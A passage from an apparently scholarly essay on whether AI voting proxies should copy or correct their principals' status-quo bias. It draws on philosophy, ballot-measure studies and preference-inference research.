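Pugh and colleagues think history accounts for much of the appeal of Cohen's examples. If Michelangelo had just finished Eve and wanted to reuse the material for something better, destroying it would seem much less wrong than destroying David. Sass (2021) argues in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that people who judge actions by their consequences can explain many such cases by counting historical significance as part of a thing's value.

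Sass's approach counts losing the bus station as one of the plan's costs, which puts it in c, while Cohen's puts it in e. The vote is the same either way, because moving 5 units from e to c lowers the second voter's net gain from 4 to −1 and her threshold from 5 to 0, so the plan still falls short by 1. But if the 5 units belonged in u, a correcting proxy would ignore them and vote yes.

### Would reflection remove the preference?

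Nebel doubts that full information would be enough to make voters drop an unreasonable attachment to the present. Experiments have found status-quo bias even when people seemed to know as much about the alternatives as about the current option, so learning more wouldn't necessarily change their minds. This matters for full idealisation, because its defenders might expect a fully informed and reflective voter to drop any such attachment.

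A designer could go further and hide from the simulated voter which option is the status quo. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device when he asked which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own talents or place in society. Rawls acknowledged that treating such facts as irrelevant is a moral claim. Nebel argues that hiding the status quo likewise assumes it is irrelevant, which is the point in dispute.

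This kind of test could lead a proxy to cast the wrong vote. Suppose the builder simulates the second bus voter and shows her two networks, labelled A and B, without saying which one the city has. Her caution comes from her regard for a station that exists, but she can't tell which network includes it, so she picks the new one because it is better by 4 units. The builder might conclude that she supports the plan on reflection, but she didn't know that her choice meant demolishing a real station.

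Nebel also considers the charge that it's arbitrary to favour an option just because it exists now. People commonly prefer an outcome because it is better for them, and few would call that irrational. Nebel thinks caring about what exists now is no more artificial than caring about oneself. Someone who believes in objective reasons can still say that the side of the road people currently drive on has nothing in its favour. But someone who thinks all reasons come from a person's own desires will find it hard to condemn a preference that the person keeps after full reflection.

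### Sorting the reasons

Nebel lists reasons for keeping the status quo that most people accept and others that critics of the bias reject. Together with the reasons above, they fit the bus example roughly as follows:

| Reason for keeping things as they are | Where it belongs | What could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Burdens of switching | c | Any exaggeration is u |
| Plans that rely on existing rules | c | Any exaggeration is u |
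| The chance of being among the losers | c | Better information may remove it |
| Effort of studying the alternatives | c for the voter | Almost nothing once a proxy does the reading |
| A margin of safety against bad outcomes | e | It is u if she would drop it on reflection |
| Protection for existing things of value | e | It is c if history is part of their value, and u if she would disown it |
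| Weighing losses more heavily than gains | u | Real distress at a loss is c |
| Money already spent | u | It is e if she would stand by it |
| Harm from acting seems worse than harm from not acting | Disputed | It is e if this is one of her moral convictions |
| The bare fact that something is current | u | It is e if she would stand by it |

The sorting is most open to dispute when feelings are involved. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap. About 90% kept their gift, though roughly half should have preferred the other one. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may have grown fond of their gifts, which wouldn't be a mistake. Likewise, if a bus passenger would really miss the old network, her sadness counts against changing it. But people can misjudge how strongly they will feel about a change,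 and if she overestimates her sadness, the excess is u.

Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, would give the pull more credit in general, arguing that inborn inclinations like this one probably have some lasting adaptive value. This is a weak reason for moving anything out of u. A tendency that once helped people survive may be no guide to voting on a sales tax, and Bostrom and Ord's doubts about evolutionary arguments apply to Janhonen's too.

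### Representing a principled conservative

Caution belongs in e if the voter would endorse it, whichever philosopher is right. A voter who would still hold Cohen's principle after hearing the objections has endorsed caution, even if the principle is false. If the objections would persuade her, her regard for the station belongs in u.

A proxy that treated all resistance to change as bias would therefore misrepresent the second bus voter. It would vote yes on every measure with a net gain above zero, while she would reject measures with a gain of up to 5 even on reflection. A designer might choose this proxy to achieve normative fidelity, but a proxy that simply copied her would represent her reflective views better.

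The proxy couldn't infer much from her party about whether she is this kind of conservative. Pugh and colleagues note that most of Cohen's work was progressive, and that his essay shows opposition to enhancement isn't confined to the right. A left-wing voter may want to protect an old station that a right-wing voter would be happy to sell to a developer.

Someone who sincerely holds a principle can also be partly biased. Nebel thinks favouring the status quo is sometimes fully rational, but warns that people may give the principle too much weight and use it to rationalise their reluctance. The danger is greatest when the status quo involves injustice or harm, which Nebel thinks usually matter more than preserving what exists. Suppose the second voter attributes all 5 units of her caution to her love of the station, but on reflection would attribute only 3 to it and the other 2 to habit. By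 her own standards, she should then vote for a plan with a net gain of 4, even though she sincerely believes her reason for opposing it.

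## How much status-quo bias there is in ballot votes

American voters pass about 40% of citizen initiatives, which are proposed laws that campaigners put on the ballot by collecting signatures, and 68% of the measures that state legislatures put to them. *Getting it Right or Playing it Safe?* (Binder, 2010) gives a simpler explanation for the lower figure than a strong preference for the status quo. Legislatures tend to share their voters' views, and nobody needs an initiative if the legislature will pass the law anyway. Initiatives are therefore often ideas that legislators have already turned down, and voters may turn them down for the same reasons.

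Pass rates alone can't show how much of the no vote comes from status-quo bias. Better evidence comes from comparing votes on the same proposal when its ballot position, its wording or the arguments around it differ.

### Tired voters

Augenblick and Nicholson (2016), in *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, found that San Diego County voters who had already faced more decisions on a ballot were more likely to leave a contest blank, vote for the status quo or pick the first candidate listed. They used precinct results from 1992 to 2002, in which the same state proposition could appear at different ballot positions. For example, voters in a precinct with a state senate race would reach the proposition one decision later than voters in a neighbouring precinct without one. Each extra position reduced support for a proposition by about 0.12 percentage points. Augenblick and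 Nicholson estimate that without choice fatigue, abstentions would fall by 8%, and 6% of the propositions in their data would have passed instead of failing.

At that rate, moving a measure from item 1 to item 30 would lower its yes vote by about 3.5 percentage points. That could decide a close vote, but if nobody switched from no to yes, only three or four voters in a hundred would switch from yes to no. So a proxy that voted as its principal does when she is fresh would usually cast the same vote as one that voted as she does when tired.

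Results from Texas suggest that position matters even less. Since 1986 the state has drawn lots to decide the order of its propositions, so popular measures are no more likely than unpopular ones to come first. Across 240 propositions up to 2015, the correlation between position and support was −0.01. Moving every proposition to the top of the ballot would have changed one result at most. In California, where the order isn't random, support fell by 0.07 points per position relative to earlier polls on the same propositions. That estimate, based on 242 results, is too small to distinguish from zero.

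These findings conflict less than they seem to. The margin of error on the Californian estimate runs from a loss of 0.31 points per position to a gain of 0.17, which includes Augenblick and Nicholson's figure. The average Texas proposition was only eighth or ninth on the list, so even if it lost 0.12 points per position, the total would be less than a point compared with being first. San Diego's propositions, by contrast, came after a series of candidate races.

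The comparisons also measure slightly different things. In San Diego, an extra race pushed the whole block of propositions further down the ballot, while the Texas lottery changes the order within the block. An extra race might affect votes on the propositions for reasons other than fatigue. And if voters turn first to the propositions they care about, the printed order would be a poor guide to how tired they are when they vote on each one.

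In both Texas and California, each additional proposition on a ballot is associated with a drop of 0.3 to 0.4 points in support for all the propositions on it, wherever they appear. Fatigue could be the cause, but ballot length isn't assigned at random, and long ballots may include more weak proposals. Voters may also resent being asked to decide so much.

Fatigue is the clearest example of unendorsed bias. Hardly anyone would defend a no that she would have marked yes an hour earlier.

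### Telling voters what the law is now

Barber, Gordon and colleagues (2017), in *Status Quo Bias in Ballot Wording*, tested whether a reminder of current law changes votes. They asked about 1,140 people online how they would vote on five policies affecting minority or voting rights. Each question came in one of three versions, chosen at random. One was neutral, one said that people currently lacked the right and asked whether to grant it, and the third said that they currently had the right and asked whether to remove it. The appendix to *Status quo bias in ballot wording* gives the share who supported the right in each case:

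| Right | Neutral wording | "Not currently granted" | "Currently granted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Voting while under guardianship for mental illness | 59% | 39% | 58% |
| High-stakes gambling on tribal land | 77% | 71% | 84% |
| Registering to vote on election day | 77% | 38% (probably a misprint for 68%) | 67% |
| Medical marijuana | 95% | 88% | 86% |
| All five | 78% | 70% | 76% |

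The 38% is probably a misprint, because it would make the column's average 64%, while 68% would give the published 70%.

Telling voters that people did not have the right reduced support by about eight points. Telling them that people already had it lowered support by a statistically insignificant two points, though it should have raised support if voters favour whatever exists. Part of this asymmetry is expected, because status-quo bias adds little support to options that are already popular. With neutral support for a right at 78%, Samuelson and Zeckhauser's formula predicts about 82% support when the right already exists and about 65% when it doesn't. Barber and colleagues found a smaller drop and no rise.

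The versions also differed in other ways. The neutral question on guardianship mentioned "mental illness", while the other two said "severe mental illness". The word "severe" can't explain the 19-point gap between those two, since both contain it. On gambling, one version asked about allowing high-stakes gambling and another about banning gambling of any kind, which is a more drastic step. The respondents were also younger and more liberal than the country's population, although weighting the results to match it made little difference.

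The wording affected the least informed people most. It barely mattered for same-sex marriage, on which most respondents had probably made up their minds. Someone who knows little about an issue may treat the current law as a sign that legislators had a reason to pass it, as the students in the 1988 budget experiment could have trusted the commission. She might well defend that habit, but it is a substitute for information, and her proxy can look up the reasons for the law and check whether they still hold.

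*Who is afraid of a change?* (Morisi, Colombo and De Angelis, 2019) tested a similar reminder on a representative sample of voters during a referendum campaign. Prompting people to think of the reform as a change to the status quo reduced support only among right-wing voters, and the effect was larger among those who knew less about politics. The prompt had no effect when people also saw campaign arguments.

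The effect appeared only on the right, which might suggest caution that these people endorse, since a principled conservative has a reason to care that something is a change. If that were the whole explanation, though, one might expect the effect to persist after people heard a few arguments and to be at least as strong among well-informed conservatives. Well-informed conservatives may have already known the reform was a change, and so learned nothing from the reminder. The experiment doesn't settle this, but it suggests that a proxy shouldn't assume everyone is equally biased toward the status quo, or infer a lasting dislike of change from someone's answer to a question asked without arguments.

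### Arguments against change

Voters may also vote no because criticism persuades them more than praise does. *Ballot Initiatives and Status Quo Bias* (Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2018) reports two survey experiments in which people read arguments for or against ballot measures. Arguments against a measure produced more no votes, but arguments in favour didn't produce more yes votes. Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz attribute this to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad information more weight than good, and reject the idea that uninformed voters vote no by default.

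If this is right, much of what looks like attachment to the status quo is a reaction to the campaign. A campaign that attacked the current law instead of praising the new one might then turn the same bias in favour of change. A proxy trained on a person's votes would also partly learn the effects of the advertisements she saw. If she voted no on a bus plan after a month of warnings about its cost, and yes on a similar plan that nobody opposed, the difference may have little to do with her views on buses.

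Some of this could still be caution that the voter endorses. She may think a credible warning should count for more than a promise, especially if the city can't easily undo the change. If an accurate warning about cost persuades her, she has learned something about c, and a correcting proxy should take the warning into account too. But she would probably disown the extra weight she gives a warning because it is vivid or because she has heard it many times.

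### Confused voters

Political consultants and journalists often say that confused voters vote no. Binder tested this with surveys and exit polls on nine ballot measures, mostly from California's 2008 elections. The share of voters who said they found a measure confusing ranged from just under 20% to more than half. On the hardest measures, people who knew a lot about politics were confused about as often as people who knew little (51% and 53%). But the evidence that confusion leads people to vote no was uneven, and Binder concludes that any such bias is much smaller than people suppose.

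Confusion made voters more likely to vote against their own stated preferences. Binder calls a vote "correct" if it matches those preferences, and almost 80% of votes did. The share was above 85% on some ballot measures and above 70% on the harder ones. Correcting every mistaken vote would rarely have changed a result.

These mistakes matter more for a proxy than for an election. Roughly one vote in five didn't match what the voter said she wanted, while fatigue might change three or four votes in a hundred over a thirty-item ballot. A proxy that copied past votes would learn from all these errors. Correcting them could change more of its principal's votes than correcting for fatigue, and many of the changes would probably be from yes to no, since confusion is only weakly linked to voting no. That is a good reason to correct misreadings, which light correction covers, before trying to estimate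 anyone's attachment to the status quo.

Voters can avoid much of this confusion without reading the legal text. On measures about same-sex marriage and parental notification of abortion, people who knew which side a prominent party or organisation had taken were about ten percentage points less likely to be confused. The economist Matsusaka (2025) gives the example of a measure called the "Forest Preservation Initiative". An environmentally minded voter can't easily tell whether it protects forests or lets timber companies cut more trees, but she can find out what the Sierra Club, an environmental group, recommends. A proxy could check the endorsements of organisations its principal trusts and tell her when they conflict with the vote it predicts she would cast.

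### Popular in polls, close at the ballot

In 2016, Nevadans voted on whether to require background checks for private gun sales. Surveys suggested that 86% of them supported checks on all sales, but the measure passed with only 50.4% of the vote.

Jonathan Robinson, Christopher Warshaw and John Sides compared state ballot results going back to 1958 with estimates of public opinion. Few polls interview enough people in any one state, so the researchers used national polls to model how opinion varies with traits such as race and education, then applied the model to each state's population (Morris 2021, *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling — but there’s a catch*). In an interview, Robinson reported a correlation of between 0.6 and 0.7 across about 200 pairs of poll estimates and ballot results (Grossmann 2022, *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*), so polls are a fairly good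 guide to which measures will do better. But measures with large majorities in the polls did much worse at the ballot than their polling suggested. This happened to conservative proposals, such as requiring parental consent for abortion, and to liberal ones, such as gun control and higher minimum wages.

Status-quo bias probably doesn't explain all of the gap. When the status quo is a no vote, Samuelson and Zeckhauser's formula reduces support for change to about 83% of its neutral level. That would lower support from 86% to 71%, leaving 21 points unexplained. This is only a rough comparison, because the formula comes from students making hypothetical choices. But the bias would have to be more than twice as strong in Nevada to account for the whole drop.

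Several other things could contribute. The survey asked a short question about a principle, while the ballot question used legal language and mentioned exceptions. The surveys covered all adults, who tend to be slightly more liberal than voters, though Morris points out that this can't explain why popular conservative measures also fall short. Partisanship may matter too. Robinson cites Nate Cohn of the *New York Times*, who found that votes on a gun measure in Maine tracked the presidential vote more closely than votes for Congress did.

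Morris reports that polls overstated support for popular policies but understated it for unpopular ones. This also raises a doubt about status-quo bias as the explanation, because a general pull towards no should lower support for both. Morris calls the pattern mean reversion, which is the tendency for extreme estimates to be followed by results nearer the middle. Errors in the opinion estimates would produce some of that on their own. About 90% of the initiatives had majority support in the polls, so there are far fewer unpopular measures to judge by.

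Robinson, Warshaw and Sides then ran two rounds of experiments to isolate the effect of the status quo, which they describe in *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?* In 2020, they asked about 3,000 people about government-run healthcare and paid family leave, and some questions described the policy as a change from the current system. In 2022, they asked about 6,000 people about Medicaid expansion, parental consent for abortion, background checks and marijuana. Some saw a standard survey question, some saw one that stressed the change, and some saw the language of a ballot measure. The researchers conclude that status-quo bias probably explains part of the gap between polls and ballot results but not all of it, and that the effect didn't always go in the direction they predicted. Robinson told Grossmann that reminding people of the status quo mostly moved those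 who were unsure or only weakly in favour, and that ballot language sometimes reduced support just as much.

Polls about the actual measure come much closer to the result. For those 242 Californian propositions, support averaged 54.5% in the last Field Poll before each election and 48.6% in the vote, with changes for individual propositions ranging from a fall of 30 points to a rise of 14. The respondents were likely voters answering about the specific proposition, which removes some of the differences that complicate the Nevada comparison. The average drop of six points still isn't purely status-quo bias, because opponents often start campaigning later than supporters and some voters hear the case against a measure only in the final weeks.

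Some results show no shortfall. The Fulcrum reports that 86% of voters in Maine backed a ban on foreign spending in ballot campaigns, while a 2022 survey had found 79% support nationwide. It also reports that polls on abortion rights matched the results of five ballot measures after adjustment for each state's politics and population. Even when a measure gets less support than polls suggested, the gap often leaves the outcome unchanged. When Cohn used four background-check votes to question issue polling, a contributor to The Hill replied that the measures had passed in three of the four states.

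### Training on opinions or on votes

The gap between polls and ballots matters to anyone building a proxy, because the proxy could learn its principal's views from either. Suppose 100 Nevadans match the statewide figures and each has a proxy. If the proxies learn from survey answers, 86 of them vote for background checks, compared with about 50 if they learn from how people actually vote on such measures. The choice of data would change the vote cast for at least 36 people, even if the builders never considered whether to copy or correct status-quo bias.

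Training a proxy on opinions can therefore correct for status-quo bias without anyone having to estimate or remove it, because the proxy never learns the tendency to vote no that appears at the ballot. This might suit a builder who wanted normative fidelity. But a builder who wanted descriptive fidelity could train on survey answers, measure accuracy against other survey answers, and never notice that the proxy votes for change more often than its principal does.

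But survey answers leave out more than bias. A voter asked whether she would like a better bus network will probably think about what she would gain, v, and much less about the costs of switching, c, or the margin of caution she endorses, e. Both bus voters might say yes, since both put v at 10, but only the first would endorse a yes on reflection. The proxy might even vote yes on a plan with v = 5 and c = 6, which would leave either voter worse off by her own standards.

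Survey answers can also misstate what people think. Someone with an unpopular view may decline to take part or give a more acceptable answer, then vote according to her real view. A proxy trained on her answers would vote for a change she never wanted, and the cause would be her inaccurate answers rather than status-quo bias.

A proxy trained on votes learns the costs and caution that surveys miss, but it also learns the effects of fatigue, confusing wording and one-sided campaigns. If the right vote is the one a person would cast on reflection, this proxy would get the first bus voter's vote wrong.

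Builders will often have more data on a principal's opinions than on their votes. Ballots are secret, so builders can't look up how a principal voted, and few people could remember how they voted on thirty measures in the last election. Surveys, conversations and social media posts are much easier to collect. The Brazilian models described earlier, for instance, learned from choices between proposals, and keeping current policy was never an option. Unless builders adjust for this, many proxies will probably be more open to change than the people they represent.

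Builders could reduce the problem by asking better questions. Like a good voter guide, a training question can state the current law, the cost of changing it and the best argument on each side. The principal's answer would then reflect more of her real costs and caution, and she could give it when she isn't tired. Stating the current law might also bring back some of the bias, since Barber and colleagues found that merely stating that a right didn't exist lowered support for it. Asking the same question with and without that statement would show the builder how much it affects her answer.

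Robinson suggests that some "smart averaging" of polls and ballot results may give the fairest account of what the public wants. Averaging makes sense for estimating the percentage of people who support a measure, but a proxy has to cast one vote. If a principal's survey answers point to yes and her past votes on similar measures point to no, averaging them would hide that she responds differently in the two settings, which is the most useful thing the proxy has learned. She may have had second thoughts about the details, or she may have voted no because the status quo was familiar. Neither record shows which, so on a measure that matters to her, the proxy should ask.

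## Can bias be told apart from preference?

A proxy can ask its principal about an important measure, but if it asks about all thirty, she might as well fill in the ballot herself. For the rest, a proxy that corrects for bias has to estimate how much of a predicted "no" vote comes from bias rather than preference, and it may have little evidence except her past choices.

### Four voters with the same record

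The two bus voters have the same voting record, and two more voters could share it. The third finds every bus plan 5 units less attractive than the first voter does, and has no status-quo bias. The fourth finds every bus plan 4 units more attractive than the first voter does, but has 4 more units of bias than the first.

| Voter | v | c | e | u | Net gain | Gain she requires | Her vote | Her vote without bias |
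|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 4 | More than 5 | No | Yes |
| Second | 10 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 4 | More than 5 | No | No |
| Third | 5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | −1 | More than 0 | No | No |
| Fourth | 14 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 8 | More than 9 | No | Yes |

Each of them would vote yes if the plan were worth slightly more than 1 extra unit to her, so the four vote the same way on every bus measure. A builder who saw only their votes couldn't tell whether a voter's bias was 0, 4 or 8 units. A longer voting record would improve a copying proxy's predictions, but it wouldn't help a correcting proxy work out how large the bias was.

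### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into her goals, represented by a reward function R, and a planner p, which contains all her errors and turns her goals into behaviour π, so p(R) = π. Even if an observer knows what she would do in every situation, any goals fit her behaviour, because the observer can always propose a planner that ignores R and produces π anyway.

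Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation, and find that three absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. For a bus voter, they would be:

- She has no goals and casts her votes mechanically.
- Her only goal is to cast exactly the votes she casts, and she pursues it perfectly.
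- Her only goal is to avoid casting those votes, and she fails every time.

Any explanation that fits her behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. The absurd explanations add almost nothing to that description, while a sensible one has to add a good deal, including how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. They ask whether anyone could measure such a bias in a single person. They also show that every sensible explanation has an about equally simple opposite, in which the person's wants and planning are both reversed.

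These results assume a reasonable choice of programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are more complex. A proxy's designers would reject an absurd explanation, such as that the principal hates everything she votes for, but simplicity is a poor guide even among sensible explanations. The simplest description of the first voter's reluctance drops u and treats all 5 units as endorsed caution, which would get her vote on the bus plan wrong.

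People do often agree about each other's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these. Light correction assumes that a voter doesn't want her vote to depend on how tired she is, which almost everyone accepts. Removing the rest of her bias requires an assumption about how much the status quo should matter to her, and philosophers disagree about that. A copying proxy needs neither assumption, because it only has to predict π.

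Programs that infer people's goals from their behaviour often assume that people choose well apart from random slips. This assumption leads to serious errors when people's mistakes are systematic. If a voter rejects thirty transport measures because of a consistent bias, such a program will infer that she strongly dislikes spending on transport. Some researchers have estimated a person's goals and a particular bias together, but they had to specify the form of the bias in advance.

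### Keeping the choices that survive a change of frame

A builder can get more information by changing the conditions in which people choose. Economists call a feature of a decision a "frame" if it affects what people choose but has no bearing on what they want, such as the order of the options. In *Beyond revealed preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose relying on the choices that stay the same when the frame changes. Roughly, option A counts as better for a person than option B only if she never chooses B when A is available.

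For the bus measure, a proxy could ask its principal which network she would pick if the old one were running, and which she would pick if the new one were. If she picks the new network both times, the proxy can vote yes. If she picks whichever is running, the method doesn't rank them, so the proxy has no answer. Bernheim and Rangel also suggest discarding choices that people make when they can't attend to or process information properly. Discarding a tired voter's no on item 30 comes close to light correction.

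This approach never overrules a choice that a person makes consistently, which should appeal to those who think the proxy should copy its principal. But it gives no guidance on measures where the bias decides the vote, which are the only measures where a proxy needs guidance to correct the bias.

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, point out another difficulty, which is that researchers usually see each person choose under only one frame. Their method estimates the preferences of a group from such data, under four assumptions:

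1. The frame doesn't affect what people want.
2. Who sees which frame is unrelated to how they would choose, as when researchers assign frames at random.
3. Anyone who would choose the same option under both frames prefers that option.
4. The frame pulls everyone it affects in the same direction.

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people in a city to choose between two bus networks and tell them that switching would cost nothing. Half read that the old network is running, and 30% of them choose the new one. The other half read that the new network is running, and 55% choose it.

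The 30% chose the new network even though the frame favoured the old one, so they would have chosen it under either frame. In the other half, 45% chose the old network against the frame, so they too would have chosen the same network under either frame. Because the two halves are alike, about 75% of the city would choose consistently, and 30/75, or 40%, of these people prefer the new network. The remaining 25% would choose whichever network is running.

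The researchers could also have averaged 30% and 55% to get 42.5%. Averaging across frames pulls the estimate towards 50%, because people who follow the frame add equally to both sides. This can matter when a measure needs more than a simple majority. If support were 54% under one frame and 76% under the other, the average would be 65%, but 69% of consistent choosers would be in favour. A measure that needed two-thirds would fail on the average but pass among consistent choosers.

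### People whose answers depend on the frame

In the bus survey, the city's true support for the new network could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the people who follow the frame prefer it, to 55%, if all of them do. The 40% figure applies to everyone only if people who follow the frame are as likely to prefer each option as people who don't, an assumption Goldin and Reck call consistency independence. If more than 80% of those who follow the frame prefer the new network, a majority of the city does too.

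Goldin and Reck expect this assumption to fail often. In their data on workplace pensions, employees who were more sensitive to the default also tended to prefer being enrolled. Voters' preferences and consistency could be linked in a similar way. A voter who would lose her bus stop has a strong reason to think hard about the measure, while one who would gain a slightly faster journey may accept the current bus service without much thought.

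Researchers can partly allow for this by comparing similar people. Suppose half of the city's residents are regular bus passengers. Among passengers, support for the new network is 40% when the old one is running and 80% when the new one is, so two-thirds of the consistent choosers prefer the new network. Among everyone else, support is 20% and 30% respectively, so 22% of the consistent choosers prefer it. If consistency independence holds within each group, 44% of the city prefers the new network, compared with the earlier estimate of 40%.

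Goldin and Reck also suggest changing how carefully people choose without changing what they want, for example by asking some of them to memorise a ten-digit number first. This reveals the preferences of people who follow the frame only when they are distracted. Ballot position could be used in the same way, since a measure's place on the ballot affects how tired voters are when they reach it but shouldn't affect whether they want what it proposes.

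The method has two other weak points. It assumes that everyone moves in the same direction, but some people might distrust whatever the city is doing and choose against the network that is running. Without that assumption, the survey can't rule out any level of support from 0% to 85%. People can also make the same mistake under both frames. A voter who wrongly believes that the new network has no night service will reject it whichever network is running, and the method will count her mistake as a preference.

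The first assumption causes the most trouble for a voting proxy. A feature isn't a frame if it matters to what people want. Someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer isn't being inconsistent. For a voter who shares Cohen's regard for existing things, whether a network already exists is more like the season than the order in which options are listed.

Suppose switching is free and the new network is better by 4 units. Both bus voters keep whichever network is already running, because each wants a gain of more than 5 before she changes anything. Even a perfect experiment that showed each of them both frames would find the same pattern for both voters. It would reveal their total reluctance, e + u, but not how much of it either would disown.

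### Asking people to revise their choices

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) found a way to test which inconsistent choices people reject. They count a choice that breaks a rule as a mistake if the person wouldn't stand by it once she understood what the rule implied.

Nielsen and Rehbeck recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and showed them six rules from the standard theory of rational choice. One was transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. For each rule, participants decided whether to have it determine a choice for them or to choose for themselves. They then chose between lotteries selected because people often break the rules on them. Whenever a participant had broken a rule she had endorsed, she saw the rule and her choices side by side. She could change her choices, drop the rule,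 do both or change nothing. Any of these decisions could determine her pay.

On average, about 85% of participants endorsed each rule. To check that they weren't just agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, and only about 10% endorsed those. But endorsing a rule didn't make people more likely to follow it. When participants saw that their choices conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%.

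Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They confirm that people want to follow the six rules, but find good evidence that people regard breaking them as a mistake for only two, transitivity and the rule that adding an option nobody picks shouldn't change the choice between the rest. They suggest that the other rules may be too complex for people to notice when they break them. If so, a person can leave a choice unchanged without endorsing it.

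Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, think the original design made the rules look too attractive. Showing the rules beside absurd opposites could make them seem more sensible, and only people who had endorsed a rule got the chance to reconsider breaking it. Their version tested four rules, left out the opposites and let everyone revise. They also chose lotteries for which people might have a good reason to break a rule. Of the violations they could classify clearly, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

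One of their lotteries shows what such a reason could be. Both options offer a 20% chance of €30. Option A also offers a 42% chance of €9, and Option B a 38% chance of €9, so A is better by the usual standard. But a single random number decides both payments, and for a fifth of the numbers A pays nothing while B pays €30. Someone who would hate to miss out on €30 that way may choose B and stand by it. In an earlier experiment with the same lottery at a third of the stakes, 42% of 90 people chose B.

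Regret may also partly explain the pull towards the status quo, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser suggested. A voter who rejects the bus plan because she would blame herself if it failed might endorse that reason or be embarrassed by it. The proxy would assign the same 5 units to e in one case and to u in the other.

None of these experiments tested for status-quo bias, but a proxy could use their design during setup. It could ask the principal whether she accepts the rule "If switching is free, my choice between two policies shouldn't depend on which one is already in force," and then show her pairs of her own answers that break it. If she changes an answer, her preference for the existing policy was probably bias. If she drops the rule, that preference is probably caution she endorses. If she leaves the conflict in place, as participants did in over a third of cases in the original study, the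 proxy still can't tell which it is. Nielsen and Rehbeck's results differ so much from those of Herweg and colleagues that a builder should also expect small changes in the questions to affect how much bias people admit to.

### What changes of mind after deliberation can show

People seem to resolve some inconsistencies in their choices when they reconsider them. Herweg and colleagues review experiments in which people faced the same lotteries again or could revise their choices, and report that choices generally moved closer to the standard theory. They also describe a study in which people answered two versions of a question separately, then saw both at once and, on average, revised their answers towards agreement. The referendum experiment by Morisi and colleagues also supports this, since reminding people that a reform was a change had no effect once they had also seen campaign arguments.

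These findings concern consistency, and consistent voters can still favour the status quo. A voter who changes her vote after an informed discussion hasn't necessarily lost a bias, because she may only have learned more about v or c. In Fernandez and Rodrik's example, information alone would reverse the result.

A better test would combine deliberation with a change in which option is presented as the status quo. Researchers could give two similar groups the same briefing on two bus networks, with free switching between them, but tell one group that the old network is running and the other that the new one is. If both groups supported the new network equally after a weekend of discussion, the participants would no longer feel the pull towards the status quo. If support still differed, some participants might have examined the pull and kept it, or the discussion might never have made them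 notice it. Researchers could help separate these possibilities by showing participants the other group's version at the end and letting them revise their answers.

### Is there a preference underneath?

All of these methods assume that removing the bias would reveal a preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt this in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They criticize "preference purification", the attempt to reconstruct what someone would have chosen if she had reasoned without error. They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that psychology offers no account of how such an agent would think.

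In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Owning the mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but the gap doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Likewise, if a voter would prefer whichever of two bus networks was already running, her inconsistency doesn't show which preference is mistaken.

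Better reasoning might not separate bias from preference. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but perfect information, attention, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner may find no decisive reason to choose either, and still feel drawn to the more prominent one. He can take it without making an error in reasoning. Similarly, a voter with SuperReasoner's abilities could know everything about two bus networks, find no decisive reason to choose either, and stay with the one she has.

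A common reply is that others can lead inconsistent people through a series of trades that leaves them poorer. Infante and colleagues point out that someone who never exchanges anything is safe from this, even though no fixed ranking of the options could explain her behaviour. A voter who always keeps the status quo is safe for the same reason. The objection that she may miss good reforms depends on what she wants, which is the point in dispute.

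Their criticism doesn't apply to clear errors. When two energy companies sell the same product, it is fairly safe to assume that a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake. Misreading a ballot measure is usually a clear error too, which is another reason light correction is easier to defend than removing all of someone's supposed bias.

Defenders of purification can answer that their view doesn't require an inner agent. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, suggests a more plausible reading, on which purified preferences are those a person ought to have, given her own desires and commitments. If a voter cares about reliable buses and regrets the no votes she cast late at night, her proxy has some evidence of what she ought to prefer, whatever is going on in her head. Bernheim avoids the problem differently, by defining welfare directly in terms of what people choose,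 without claiming that objectives underlie those choices.

But Thoma thinks purification often fails even on the more plausible reading. Suppose someone is choosing between a small flat near work and a large one near the countryside. She cares about space, commuting and nature, but has never decided how much each matters. Rationality may require her to form a definite preference without requiring any particular one. Until she does, there may be no fact about which flat she ought to prefer. Thoma calls it a fallacy to infer from "she should have a precise preference" that she already has one for others to find.

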